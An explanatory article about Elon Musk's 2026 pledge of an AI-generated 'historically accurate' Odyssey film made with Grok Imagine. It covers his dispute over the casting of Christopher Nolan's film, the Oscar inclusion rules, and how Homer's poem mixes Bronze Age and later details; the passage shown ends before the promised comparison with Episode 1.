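# Elon Musk's promise of a historically accurate AI Odyssey, and how its first episode compares with Christopher Nolan's film

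## Background: Homer's poem, Nolan's film and Grok Imagine

In July 2026 Elon Musk promised a full-length AI film of the *Odyssey*, the ancient Greek epic traditionally attributed to Homer. He said on the social network X that the film would be made with Grok Imagine, his AI company's image and video generator, and would appear before the end of the year. It was to be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, whose casting Musk had attacked for months, had been released a few days earlier. On 23 October the Grok Imagine account posted the seven-minute Episode 1 of an "Odyssey series". Wonder Studios, an AI film studio founded in 2025, made it with the director Dev Walker.

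Much of the argument about the two productions concerns their faithfulness to Homer's poem, which many of the people arguing know only vaguely.

### The poem

The *Odyssey* has about 12,000 lines, divided into twenty-four books. Its hero, Odysseus, is king of the island of Ithaca. He spends ten years fighting at Troy, where he comes up with the trick of the wooden horse, and another ten getting home, losing all his ships and men on the way. Meanwhile more than a hundred suitors have moved into his house. They eat his livestock and press his wife, Penelope, to marry one of them. She puts them off for years by promising to choose when she has finished weaving a shroud, which she unpicks each night. Their son, Telemachus, who was a baby when Odysseus sailed, is now about twenty and cannot throw the suitors out.

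Homer's poem opens some twenty years after Odysseus left home, rather than at Troy or with the voyage. The gods agree that he should return, and Athena, the goddess of wisdom and his protector, goes in disguise to Ithaca, where she sends Telemachus to look for news of his father. He reaches Sparta and the court of King Menelaus, whose wife Helen, the cause of the war, is back at his side. Odysseus does not appear until the fifth book. The nymph Calypso has kept him on her island for seven years and has offered him immortality, and he sits on the shore and weeps. Sarah-Jane Murray, who teaches the poem at Baylor University in Texas, says in the university's *The Odyssey on the Big Screen* (2026) that a few students in every class object that this is not how they imagine the hero of Troy.

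Calypso lets Odysseus go on the gods' orders. He builds a raft, the sea god Poseidon wrecks it, and he comes ashore in the land of the Phaeacians. At their king's table he finally tells the adventures the poem is best known for: the one-eyed Cyclops Polyphemus, whom he blinds; the witch Circe, who turns his men into pigs; the visit to the dead; the Sirens; the sea monster Scylla; and the whirlpool Charybdis. The audience therefore hears about the monsters from Odysseus himself, who is a practised liar. The fall of Troy is also told only in retrospect, by Menelaus and others and in a bard's song. A film that starts with the burning city, or with the fleet sailing away from it, therefore changes the order in which Homer tells the story.

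The second half takes place on Ithaca, where Athena disguises Odysseus as an old beggar. His old dog recognizes him and dies, and his swineherd, Eumaeus, takes him in without realizing who he is. Penelope announces that she will marry whoever can string her husband's bow and shoot through a row of axes. Odysseus, still disguised, does it, then turns the bow on the suitors and kills them with his son's help. Penelope does not trust him until he proves he knows the secret of how he built their bed. The poem spans about forty days from its first scene to its last.

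Scholars generally date the poem to between 750 and 650 BC, according to *Christopher Nolan's The Odyssey Cast, Plot & IMAX Details*, a guide from the film-production software company StudioBinder. Tradition sets the Trojan War in the Late Bronze Age, which in Greece lasted from roughly 1600 to 1100 BC. The poem was composed several centuries after the supposed events and mixes objects and customs from more than one period.

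For much of that gap the Greeks had no writing, and singers carried the stories. The best evidence is in the verse, which is full of phrases repeated unchanged, such as "rosy-fingered Dawn". In the 1920s and 1930s the American scholar Milman Parry argued that singers used these phrases to compose as they performed. Each phrase fills a fixed stretch of the line, so a singer who knew enough of them could compose aloud, at speed, without a text. A song made this way has no single correct version until somebody writes one down. Parry then recorded singers in Yugoslavia who were still composing in much the same way.

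This is one reason to doubt that a single Homer existed, and no reliable record of his life survives. Some ancient scholars already credited the *Odyssey* and the *Iliad*, the other epic under his name, to two different poets. In 1795 the German philologist Friedrich August Wolf argued that later editors had assembled both from shorter songs. Many scholars now think that one gifted poet shaped inherited material into roughly the *Odyssey* we have, but others still credit a long tradition with no central author. Either way, "the art of Homer" has to mean the surviving poem, because nobody can know what the man intended. Later storytellers did not consider faithful copying a virtue. Murray, a medievalist by training, says that in the Middle Ages it was close to an insult to repeat someone's story word for word; a teller would add a scene or a love interest, or cut what he disliked.

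### Nolan's film

Nolan wrote and directed his version, and Universal Pictures released it on 17 July 2026. It runs 173 minutes and cost an estimated $250 million, more than any of his earlier films. It stars Matt Damon as Odysseus, Anne Hathaway as Penelope and Tom Holland as Telemachus. Robert Pattinson plays Antinous, the worst of the suitors. The cast also includes Zendaya as Athena, Charlize Theron as Calypso and Samantha Morton as Circe.

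Two other roles matter for the dispute. Lupita Nyong'o, a Kenyan-Mexican actress, plays both Helen and Helen's sister Clytemnestra, who murders her husband Agamemnon, the Greek commander, when he comes home from the war. Musk's complaints centred on her casting. Elliot Page plays Sinon, a soldier whom the Greeks sacrifice as a decoy so that the Trojans will accept the horse. Before the release, Page was rumoured to be playing Achilles, the greatest Greek fighter. Sinon is not in the *Odyssey*, and Nolan took him from Virgil's Roman epic, the *Aeneid*, and from other myths.

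Like Homer's poem, the film tells its story out of order, cutting between Telemachus's search and his father's memories. Its treatment of the gods is Nolan's own. He wanted to film myth realistically, and his solution was to start from the idea that "everything that is now explained by science was once supernatural", as he told *Empire* magazine in a remark quoted by StudioBinder. The film therefore shows Poseidon's anger as a violent sea and Zeus as thunder. Athena appears in person, but as a young priestess who died in the sack of Troy, so a viewer may take her for a goddess or for Odysseus's guilt.

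The film's plot also differs considerably from Homer's. Lotus flowers on Calypso's island rob Odysseus of his memory, and he drifts from there straight to Ithaca without staying with the Phaeacians. He confesses to Penelope what he did at Troy and begs her forgiveness. After the killing of the suitors, he hands the throne to Telemachus and sails into exile with her, whereas Homer's Odysseus takes back his house and kingdom. Nolan's film is therefore a poor standard for judging another adaptation's fidelity to the poem, since an adaptation could differ from the film in every scene and be either closer to Homer or further away.

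Nolan's film was made about as differently from a generated video as a blockbuster can be. The crew shot it between February and August 2025 on location in Morocco, Greece, Italy, Iceland, Scotland and the disputed Western Sahara, with further work in Malta and in a water tank in Los Angeles. It is the first feature film shot entirely on IMAX film cameras. These use a very large negative and hold only about three minutes of film, so the actors had to stop in the middle of long scenes while the crew reloaded. Nolan prefers practical effects, which happen in front of the camera. The Trojan Horse was a real object eleven metres tall, and the actor Bill Irwin performed the Cyclops with a full-scale puppet. Seven-foot stuntmen played a race of giants and fought doubles about five feet tall. Odysseus's warship was a modern Viking longship, which the production sailed from one location to the next.

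The film still used a fair amount of computer imagery. DNEG's *Christopher Nolan's The Odyssey now playing in theatres!* names the company as the film's sole visual-effects partner, and its artists worked on some 400 shots. They altered all the Cyclops footage and built most of Scylla digitally. *Empire*'s review, one of those DNEG chose to reprint, praises how the film blends puppets, stunt performers and computer imagery. Both the film and Episode 1 therefore relied on computers, but Nolan's digital artists mostly worked on footage of real people, places and objects, which a video generator doesn't need.

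Most critics were enthusiastic. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 94% of 517 reviews are positive, and Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives the film 88 out of 100. Audiences polled as they left the cinema gave it an A. In early December the National Board of Review and the American Film Institute both put it among their ten best films of the year. Scholars of Greek were less enthusiastic. Emily Wilson, whose 2017 translation Nolan had drawn on, wrote in the *London Review of Books* that he had made a conventional action film and lost the resourcefulness and moral ambiguity of Homer's hero. The classicist Mary Beard missed the poem's humour and sex. In *The New Yorker* Richard Brody complained that Nolan "turns an epic poem prosaic". Historians also found fault with the costumes, armour and ships. People with no evident interest in Musk's quarrel raised these objections, so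 it was possible to find the film unfaithful without objecting to its cast.

None of this hurt ticket sales. *Christopher Nolan's The Odyssey Tops the Global Box Office* (2026), from the studio, NBCUniversal, put the opening weekend at $263.8 million worldwide, Nolan's largest. On 10 August, NBCUniversal's *Universal and Syncopy's 'The Odyssey' Becomes the Highest Grossing Film* (2026) announced that it had become the highest-grossing film of his career, within a month of its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film*, gave a total of $1.79 billion on 27 October, four days after Episode 1 came out. GamesRadar+'s *After making $1.8 billion, Christopher Nolan's epic The Odyssey returns once again* gave $1.8 billion in November. By early December the total was $1.806 billion, about $626 million of it from the United States and Canada.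 That is a record for a film rated R, which in the United States bars under-17s who come without an adult. The total may still grow, because the film was due to return to 1,000 cinemas in December, according to Fuster (2026) in *'The Odyssey' Will Return to Theaters, Including Imax 70mm, in December*.

### Grok Imagine and its owner

Grok Imagine is a program that turns a written description, or prompt, into video. Developers train such programs on huge numbers of captioned images and videos. Training adjusts a program's internal settings until they capture which visual patterns go with which words, such as how a wooden ship in a storm tends to look and how its sail tends to move from one frame to the next. In the most common design, called diffusion, each new clip begins as random noise, like the picture on an untuned television. The program removes a little of the noise at a time, bringing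 the frames closer to something that fits the prompt. Users can often supply reference images as well, to keep a face, costume or place consistent.

Grok Imagine produces short clips. Anyone who wants a scene, let alone a film, has to write many prompts, discard the failures and edit the rest together, and details such as a helmet or a nose may change from one clip to the next. Historical accuracy is harder still. A video generator does not look up archaeological records unless its makers add a way to do so. A prompt for "a Greek warrior" will produce something like the Greek warriors in the training material, which are likely to include many film costumes and few excavated suits of Bronze Age armour. Whether the result suits the period depends largely on what the people writing the prompts know, ask for and reject.

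Grok Imagine has been publicly available since 2025, and its latest update came in July 2026, the month of the pledge. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it makes still images as well as video at up to 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television. He also notes that, unlike rival tools such as Runway and Google's Veo, it has a "spicy mode" for sexual material, which has brought its makers some criticism.

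The company that makes Grok Imagine has been renamed SpaceXAI since the tool appeared. Musk founded it as xAI in 2023 and said that he wanted a "truth seeking" AI, according to Fortune (2026). The video tool is named after the company's best-known product, the chatbot Grok. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI and paid in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the purchase as an attempt to use one of Musk's most successful businesses to support an AI company with mixed results.

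In May Musk said that xAI would cease to be a separate company and become the AI products of SpaceX. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and on 6 July the AI business took the name SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI also owns X (Gizmodo, 2026). Two weeks later, Musk made his pledge in a post on his own network about a product of his own company, which had been on the stock market for little more than a month.

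## January to July 2026: Musk's objections to Nolan's film and his pledge

Musk was predicting full-length films from Grok months before he complained about Nolan's cast. On 5 October 2025 he announced a faster version of Grok Imagine, a few days after OpenAI released a rival video generator, Sora 2. The next day, according to Ganguly in *'Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year'*, Musk reposted an X user's praise for the "realistic movie scenes" that Grok Imagine could now produce. He added that Grok would produce a film that was "at least watchable" by the end of 2026, and "really good movies" the year after.

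PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's AI-fuelled fever dream gets even hotter* (2025) reports that around the same time, Musk promised "a great AI-generated game" by the same deadline, in a post with a short clip of a man on a unicycle charging a burning tank. Both posts were general boasts about the technology's future. The film had no title or subject, and Musk promised only that it would be watchable in 2026, with good films to follow a year later.

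### The posts about the cast

Musk first complained about Nolan on 31 January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Attacks Christopher Nolan for Casting Lupita Nyong'o* (2026). Nobody had yet confirmed Nyong'o's role, but an X user, relying on reports that she was playing Helen, objected that Helen was blonde, "fair skinned" and so beautiful that she set off a war. The user said that casting her otherwise made the premise "incoherent" and was "an insult to the author". Musk's whole reply was "Chris Nolan has lost his integrity." Euronews (2026) called the racist implications of the user's post "glaring".

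*Fury after Elon Musk questions Lupita Nyong'o's role in new film*, in Kenya's The Standard, later reported that Musk had called the casting an "insult" to Homer, but the word was the other user's. Much of Musk's contribution to the dispute consisted of a word or two of approval under other people's posts, and the press often did not distinguish his words from theirs.

On 12 May Nolan confirmed in an interview with *Time* that Nyong'o was playing both Helen and Clytemnestra. Matt Walsh, a conservative commentator, responded that "not one person on the planet" really thinks Nyong'o is the most beautiful woman in the world. He said Nolan was a "coward" who knew that people would call him racist if he gave the part to a white woman. Musk replied "True." TheWrap's *Elon Musk Questions Lupita Nyong'o's Beauty in Reignited Crusade Against 'The Odyssey'* (2026) collects this and other replies from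 the same day. Musk called a meme mocking Page, who is transgender, a "banger". When somebody proposed rewatching *Troy*, the 2004 film with Brad Pitt as Achilles, he wrote "Troy is an epic movie."

The memes and TheWrap repeated as fact the rumour that Page was playing Achilles. Page actually played Sinon, who does not appear in the *Odyssey*, so the casting could not contradict Homer's description of the character, whatever other objections people had to it.

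Also in May, a user pointed out that the Academy Awards now have diversity requirements, and Musk answered that Nolan "wants the awards", according to Fox News. Musk was travelling in China with President Trump around this time, according to Greek Reporter's *Musk Blasts Nolan's "Odyssey"* (2026). To Vima's *Culture Wars Engulf Nolan's The Odyssey as Elon Musk Fuels Casting Backlash* (2026) reports that he replied "True" to a user who called the casting racist against Greeks.

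Musk soon made the Oscar claim himself, writing that Nolan had "desecrated the Odyssey so that he would be eligible for an ...". He then demanded to know which "asshole" had added "DEI lies" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) to the eligibility rules, and argued that the prize should simply go to the best film. *'DEI Lies': Elon Musk Accuses Oscars of Forcing Diversity* (IBTimes UK) quotes both posts. On 22 May, Musk wrote that "Chris Nolan is an anti-White racist". *Elon Musk Says Grok Will Make an AI 'Odyssey' Film* (Ritman, 2026) quotes this post but wrongly dates it to March.

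### What the Oscar rules require

Most of these posts are opinions or insults, but readers can check the claim about the Oscars against the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Representation and Inclusion Standards*. The Academy introduced these in 2020 and applied them in full from the 2024 awards.

They cover Best Picture and nothing else. A film that ignores them can still win Best Director, the acting prizes and the rest, so "eligible for an Academy Award" was wrong from the start. For Best Picture, a film's makers must submit a confidential form showing that it meets any two of four standards:

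- Standard A is about the screen. A film meets it if at least one lead or significant supporting actor comes from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group. Alternatively, 30% of the remaining cast can come from at least two underrepresented groups, of which women are one, or the story can centre on such a group.
- Standard B is about the crew. Two heads of department from underrepresented groups are enough, if at least one of them is from a racial or ethnic minority. So are six people from such minorities in other key jobs, or an overall crew that is 30% from underrepresented groups.
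- Standard C is about access to the industry, and the companies behind a film can meet it with paid apprenticeships or training.
- Standard D asks for several senior executives or consultants from underrepresented groups in areas such as marketing and distribution.

A film needs to meet any two of the Academy's four standards, so it can qualify through B and C, B and D, or C and D regardless of its casting. Casting alone cannot qualify a film because it can satisfy only Standard A, and the producer would still need to meet another standard behind the camera or within the company.

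Large studios can qualify even more easily. As the IBTimes article on "DEI lies" explains, standards C and D depend on the studio or distributor, and a company that meets them does so for all its films. Universal could therefore qualify a film before casting began. No Film School's *The Internet is Wrong About the Oscars' Diversity Rules and 'The Odyssey'*, drawing on a report in *Variety*, says that even a film with an entirely white and male cast could qualify this way. By the Academy's assessment, every past Best Picture winner would have met the standards.

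Nolan had good reason to know this, because his previous film, *Oppenheimer*, had white actors in nearly all its main roles and still won Best Picture in 2024, the first year in which the rules fully applied. It was also a Universal release. *The Odyssey* already met Standard A without a Black actress as Helen. Zendaya, who plays Athena, and John Leguizamo, who was born in Colombia and plays the swineherd Eumaeus, could each satisfy the standard as a significant supporting actor.

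A weaker version of Musk's claim is defensible, because the Oscar eligibility rules give some credit for a diverse cast, and a small production company with no apprentices might find casting the easiest way to qualify. The forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which standards a film relied on. Nolan may well want another Oscar, but he did not need Nyong'o, or any other actor, to be eligible for one, and Musk produced no evidence that Nolan thought otherwise.

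### The case against the casting, and the replies

Even without the Oscar theory and the abuse, the objection to the casting needs an answer. A poet can call Helen beautiful and leave the listener to imagine her, but a film has to choose a face, and the audience has to believe that kings went to war over it. Nolan also took great trouble over physical reality, down to building the horse, so one might ask why it matters that the horse is made of wood but not that Helen looks like a woman from Sparta. Critics can also accuse studios of inconsistency. Few studios today would cast a white actor as the hero of a West African epic, because they accept that such a story belongs to a people, and Greeks could ask for the same courtesy.

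The first part of this argument is the weakest. The plot needs the other characters to find Helen beautiful, and it stays coherent with Nyong'o in the role unless one already agrees with Walsh that nobody could find Nyong'o beautiful. The actor Alec Baldwin disagreed with him, posting a picture of her on Instagram with a note to Musk that read "but she is the most beautiful woman in the world". Whoopi Goldberg and her co-hosts discussed the matter on the talk show *The View*. No Film School points out that a Black actress had played Helen before, when Orson Welles cast the American singer and actress Eartha Kitt in the role on stage in 1950.

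Nolan defended his choice in terms of performance, saying that the role needed "strength" and "poise" and that Nyong'o had both. She made a similar point, saying, "You can't perform beauty." According to TV One's *Lupita Nyong'o Had The Perfect Response To 'Odyssey' Hate*, she told *ELLE* that she was "very supportive of Chris' intention" in casting people of colour. She wanted the cast to be "representative of the world".

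The complaint about Greek heritage is harder to dismiss, and people with no fondness for Musk have made it. The Greek film critic Chris Cotonou, in *The Guardian*, called Nyong'o's aim an "honourable intention" but said that it made the lack of Greek actors "even more glaring". This criticism is fair, but it applies just as much to Matt Damon, whose ancestry Musk and the people he agreed with were not complaining about. It also applies to *Troy*, which Musk had praised and in which a German actress plays Helen. *Troy* is no more faithful to the story. Menelaus dies in it during the war, whereas in the *Odyssey* he is alive in Sparta, entertaining Telemachus.

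On the inconsistency, defenders of the film usually reply that white actors have always had plenty of classical roles while Black actors have had few, so the two kinds of casting do not have the same effect. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what one thinks casting is for. It has little to do with historical accuracy, and it is a separate question from what Homer says about his characters' looks.

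### From the *Iliad* trailer to the opening weekend

During this argument, Musk's company had begun using Homer to promote Grok Imagine. On 17 June the company, then still called xAI, posted a trailer that a creator known as Heavy Pulp had made with a new version of the tool, Grok Imagine Video 1.5. xAI praised the trailer as "worthy of the big screen". Tomorrow's World Today (2026) reports that viewers were struck by how consistent the faces stayed, because consistency is usually a weak point of AI video. Musk shared the post and added "Full movies by the end of the year."

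The trailer was for an imagined film of the *Iliad*. Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood* (2026) misidentifies it as an *Odyssey*, but the marching armies and charging chariots it describes belong to the Trojan War, the subject of the *Iliad*. The article names the creator as David Thompson, who assembled 36 shots into a little over two minutes in the style of a 1970s Hollywood epic. Teslarati, which follows Musk's companies closely, was very impressed, but thought that keeping a whole film coherent remained a problem, along with energy use and the copyright in the training material.

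Musk's June post went slightly further than his October forecast. He now referred to films in the plural and no longer said how good they would be. He still did not mention Nolan.

Musk did not connect the two subjects for another month. In early July the final trailer for Nolan's film came out, and a Greek writer, Homer Pavlos, posted that it had collected 428,000 dislikes and was the most shameful moment of the director's career. Musk replied that Nolan was desecrating Homer and grovelling to the "woke" rules of the Oscars, according to *马斯克再次抨击诺兰《奥德赛》 为得奥斯卡迎合DEI“觉醒”文化* (2026) on the Chinese games site 3DM. He had made the same accusation in May, and several publications had by then explained how the rules work. Lenta.ru's *Кристофера Нолана обвинили в осквернении Гомера* (2026) repeated the charge in Russia on 6 July, the day of the London premiere. Two days later Musk joined an attack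 on one of the actors and apparently picked the wrong person, according to Raw Story's *Musk slams famous actor in 'woke' movie meltdown* (2026).

All these posts came before the film opened to the public, so Musk was judging casting news and trailers. The film opened on 17 July and had the best first weekend of Nolan's career. For a few days, Musk posted little or nothing about it.

### The pledge

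Musk later said he wanted lines "taken straight from the original poem and delivered in Homeric Greek", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Marvel Director Slams Musk's 'Worthless' Take on 'The Odyssey'* (2026). Mel Gibson did something similar in *The Passion of the Christ* (2004), whose actors speak Aramaic, Hebrew and Latin.

Musk then made his pledge at about 10:40 p.m. on Tuesday 21 July in the United States, when it was already 22 July in Europe. "Before this year ends," he wrote, "Grok Imagine will make a full-length movie of The Odyssey that is historically ...". He no longer mentioned Homeric Greek.

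The post included a three-minute video, also by Heavy Pulp, in which Odysseus talks with Calypso. Salon says that Musk offered it as a preview of what Grok could do. A conversation between two people is fairly easy to keep consistent, so the clip could not show whether the tool would handle a hall full of suitors or keep a crew looking the same from Troy to Scylla. Ritman noted that the whole AI-generated cast was white.

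The pledge is a single sentence and omits most of what a studio would announce, including the running time, budget, director, writer and where people could see the film. Musk also did not say what he meant by historical accuracy or who would judge it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) notes how few technical details he gave, and says that a feature needs a screenplay, dialogue, voices, music and editing as well as convincing pictures. Its headline says that Grok "is making" the film, but Musk had written only that Grok would make it.

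Even so, the sentence is specific enough to test. It has five parts.

1. Full length. The lowest reasonable bar is the one in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *317 Feature Films in Contention for 98th Academy Awards*, which requires a feature to run for more than 40 minutes. Most people would expect about ninety. Nolan's film runs for nearly three hours, but nothing in the pledge says that Musk's has to match it.

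2. Finished by 31 December 2026. This is the clearest of the five. One could quibble over whether "make" includes release, but a film that nobody can watch would not persuade many people.

3. Made by Grok Imagine. Read strictly, this would mean that the program produces everything, including the script and the music. On a looser reading, people write, select and edit while Grok Imagine supplies the pictures. The clip attached to the pledge supports the looser reading, since a person had made it with the tool.

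4. Historically accurate. A test of period accuracy needs a period, and Musk did not name one. Once somebody chooses, say, the Late Bronze Age, it is possible to compare the armour, ships and buildings on screen with what archaeologists have found.

5. True to the art of Homer. At the least this asks for textual fidelity, so that the events and characters agree with the poem. "Art" seems to ask for more than a correct plot, perhaps for something of how Homer tells the story. This is the hardest part to score, and people who know the poem well will disagree about it.

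The list does not include quality, although in October Musk had at least said "watchable". One X user noticed the omission at once and thought it "very important to note" that he "did not say it was going to be good".

### First reactions

The reply that drew most attention came from Musk's own chatbot, Grok. The next morning an X user asked it about the odds, and its answer, reproduced in Raw Story's *'Low odds': Elon Musk's vow to make Grok 'Odyssey' immediately fact-checked* (2026), began "Low odds". It described short scenes as "already impressive" but "coherent 90+ minutes with perfect continuity" as "a steep technical climb". It added that the film, if it appeared, might score between 80 and 88 on Rotten Tomatoes, with some critics objecting to an AI author.

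The chatbot's answer was funny, but it is weak evidence, because there is no reason to think it had any information about the company's plans, and it would probably give a cautious answer about almost any deadline this ambitious. It did identify the right difficulty, which is continuity. Thompson's *Iliad* trailer used 36 shots for about two minutes. At that pace a ninety-minute film would need about 1,500. Films cut more slowly than trailers, but this one would still need at least hundreds of shots, and Odysseus would have to look the same throughout. Tom's Guide also raised the problem of continuity, and added that a coherent feature would be among the biggest milestones AI video had reached.

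Film people were mostly scornful. A film editor who posts as mtsw was disappointed that Musk would not direct a rival film himself, because that could have been bad in many ways, while AI "slop" would be bad in only one. Scott Derrickson, who directed Marvel's *Doctor Strange*, called Musk's opinion of Nolan's film "worthless". Salon accused Musk of paying for a worse *Odyssey* "to appease right-wing cranks". These reactions come largely from outlets and users who already disliked Musk, so they are a poor guide to how the public reacted.

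Much of the mockery was about the phrase "historically accurate". Scott Barber, a literature teacher, quoted it and added, "There is a cyclops." The Nightly's *Elon Musk's anti-Odyssey tantrum reaches delusional new heights* pointed out that in the myths Helen hatches from an egg after Zeus fathers her in the form of a swan, and asked how anyone could portray such a person accurately. nss magazine's *Elon Musk didn't like Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* called the idea a paradox because the poem gathers myths and does not record verifiable events. These objections show that no film can be accurate about the poem's events, but they don't rule out accuracy about a sword or a ship.

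Others thought the phrase was about the cast's race rather than swords. "By historically accurate, he means whiter than Christmas at Cracker Barrel," the actor Colman Domingo said on the talk show *Jimmy Kimmel Live!*, referring to an American chain of country-style restaurants (The News International, *Colman Domingo mocks Elon Musk over 'The Odyssey' ambitions*, 2026). Ritman presumed the same. This interpretation is reasonable, because Musk had spent months on the race of one actress and the gender of one actor, and hardly any time on armour, ships or houses, where historians found plenty to criticize in Nolan's film.

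Tom's Guide read the phrase more generously, supposing that Musk wanted a film faithful to both Homer's descriptions and the story's ancient Greek setting. Those two standards sometimes conflict, because a costume designer who followed the poem exactly would get some Bronze Age details wrong.

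## What "historically accurate" can mean for the Odyssey

A film could get almost everything in Homer's Cyclops scene historically right except the giant. The Cyclops keeps sheep, makes cheese and drinks wine from a bowl, and his visitors arrive by ship. Archaeologists know a good deal about ancient Greek bowls and ships. The most common reply to Musk's pledge, some version of Scott Barber's "There is a cyclops," therefore proves less than it seems to, though tbreak, a technology site, thought Barber had captured the problem neatly.

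Classicists who complain about costumes usually have something like this in mind. CANE's *The Odyssey (2026) Has a Historical Accuracy Problem (But Not That One)*, from an association of classics teachers in New England, uses the term "historical authenticity" instead. A film meets this standard if it looks as if its makers wanted it to feel that it could take place in the Bronze Age, even if it includes a one-eyed giant. The story also draws on real places. UCF's *Song for the Ages* describes how Heinrich Schliemann, a German businessman, began digging at the site of Troy in 1870 and at Mycenae, Agamemnon's city, in 1876. His local workers found Bronze Age objects at both sites. A designer can copy these objects, although they don't show that Odysseus lived.

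*An Ancient Historian’s Breakdown of Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026), a post on the ancient-history blog Tales of Times Forgotten, raises a better objection than the Cyclops. It argues that a historically accurate *Odyssey* is impossible because the poem takes place in the Age of Heroes, an imaginary past that matches no real century. In the real Late Bronze Age, powerful kings ruled Greece from palaces, and their scribes kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Homer's kings are local strongmen without scribes, and writing appears only once in the two epics, in the *Iliad*, as sinister marks on a folded tablet. The epics also leave out the Hittites, whose empire dominated Asia Minor, and include as a major goddess Aphrodite, whom no Bronze Age source mentions.

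The blog is right about the poem, but a film can be more specific about its period. King Arthur's world is no more real than Odysseus's, yet a director can set his story in the Britain of AD 500, or dress him in the plate armour of the fifteenth century, when Thomas Malory wrote about him, and historians can judge how accurate the result is. This requires the director to choose a period, which Musk did not do.

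He could have meant any of three standards:

- Period accuracy to the Late Bronze Age, when tradition puts the Trojan War.
- Period accuracy to the poet's own time, roughly 750 to 650 BC. Homer's first listeners probably pictured the heroes with the ships and armour of these years.
- Textual fidelity, which means following the poem even where it describes things that no Greek of any period owned or saw.

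tbreak called fidelity to Homer and historical realism "two separate ambitions". Realism itself has to be split again, because about five hundred years separate the supposed war from the poem.

### Why the standards conflict

Homer didn't describe one period consistently. If he had, a designer could satisfy at least two of these standards at once. The best-known Bronze Age relic in his poems is the helmet that the warrior Meriones lends Odysseus in the tenth book of the *Iliad*, a leather cap covered with rows of boar's tusks. Archaeologists have found helmets of this kind, including one from the fourteenth century BC that is now in Athens. Greeks had stopped making them centuries before the *Iliad* was composed. Tales of Times Forgotten calls the passage the only undisputed description of a Bronze Age object in either epic. The poet seems to have known that the helmet was old, since he lists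 its previous owners, beginning with Odysseus's grandfather, who stole it.

The *Odyssey*'s metalwork, however, points to a time after the Bronze Age. When Odysseus drives the burning stake into the Cyclops's eye (9.391–393), it hisses like an axe that a smith plunges into cold water, which Homer says gives iron its strength. Bronze doesn't harden like that. The comparison works only for people who have seen a blacksmith, and iron was rare in Greece until after the Bronze Age. The blog says that ordinary tools in Homer are "invariably" iron, which is slightly overstated, because Calypso gives Odysseus a bronze axe to build his raft. The heroes' weapons are nearly all bronze, yet Odysseus quotes a proverb that iron by itself draws a man to fight, which makes little sense unless men fought with iron.

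Funerals show the same mixture. Odysseus's crew burn their dead comrade Elpenor with his armour, and the ghost of Odysseus's mother tells him that fire destroys the flesh after death. Greeks of the Late Bronze Age mostly buried their dead unburnt, often in family tombs cut into hillsides. Cremation spread as the period ended and became common in several regions over the following centuries.

Even the floor of Odysseus's house can't easily match both the poem and the archaeology. To set up the axes for the archery contest, Telemachus digs a long trench and stamps the earth down around them, apparently inside the hall. But the throne room of the Late Bronze Age palace excavated at Pylos had a floor of painted plaster. A designer who copied it would get the period right, but the hall would have no earth floor for Telemachus to dig.

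The conflict extends to clothes. In the poem, a suitor gives Penelope a robe with twelve gold pins, and Odysseus wore a purple cloak with a gold brooch shaped like a hound holding down a fawn. Late Bronze Age wall paintings show women of the court in flounced skirts and tight, open bodices. Long dresses that need such pins belong mainly to later centuries, so a costume designer has to choose whether to dress Penelope as in the paintings or as in the poem.

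Armour is harder still. The best-preserved suit from the Late Bronze Age, found in a tomb at Dendra near Mycenae, is a cylinder of bronze plates with a high collar, and nothing in Homer clearly matches it. The helmet that most people think of as Greek, with a long nose-guard and cheek-pieces that cover the face, is the Corinthian type. It appeared around 700 BC, which suits the poet's time but is about five centuries too late for Troy.

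Some of what Homer describes belongs to no historical period. The scholar Peter Gainsford, whom the blog quotes, calls this "false archaism", meaning a later poet's idea of how the past must have been. In the *Iliad* one hero hands another a suit of solid gold armour, which would be too heavy and too soft to fight in. Heroes also ride to battle in chariots and then get down to fight on foot. The blog reads this as a guess by a poet who knew chariots only from races, although specialists disagree about how Bronze Age Greeks used them.

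Ships are easier to get right, because long, open galleys with oars and a single sail existed in both periods. Homer's are black with red bows. Mental Floss describes Odysseus's ship as a penteconter, a galley about ninety feet long with fifty rowers. The name and the standard design belong to the poet's age rather than to Troy's, but a careful designer could build a ship that would draw few serious objections.

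The poem also leaves out many details that a film has to show. For example, Homer never says what the Sirens look like. Greek artists depicted them as birds with women's faces, and that image is now so familiar that Tales of Times Forgotten lists bird-bodied Sirens among the poem's fantastical elements. A film can leave out the bird bodies without contradicting the poem, though including them would match ancient art.

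Musk's wish for dialogue in Homeric Greek runs into a similar difficulty. Singers composed in a mixture of dialects and of old and new forms that nobody used in everyday speech. A Bronze Age king of Ithaca would have spoken something closer to the Greek of the Linear B tablets. Homeric Greek would therefore be faithful to the text but wrong for the period, though still much closer than English. As the blog points out, a British accent is no more authentic than an American one.

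### What Homer's people look like

Musk's allies in the casting dispute appealed to Homer, so the Greek matters here. According to *Christopher Nolan's 'The Odyssey' Recognizes the Epic's Universal Resonance* (Kluzak, 2026), the post Musk answered claimed that the text describes Helen as "fair skinned" and "blonde". One of these two descriptions has some support in the text.

The support is the adjective *leukōlenos*, "white-armed". During the fight with the suitors (22.227), Athena taunts Odysseus by telling him he has lost the strength he had when he fought nine years for white-armed Helen. The word is a stock epithet of the kind Parry studied. Homer also uses it of the goddess Hera, the Phaeacian princess Nausicaa and even Penelope's slave women, so the audience learns very little about Helen in particular from it. It belongs to a convention older than Homer, in which painters made women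 white and men reddish brown. Pale arms suggested a woman who did not work in the sun.

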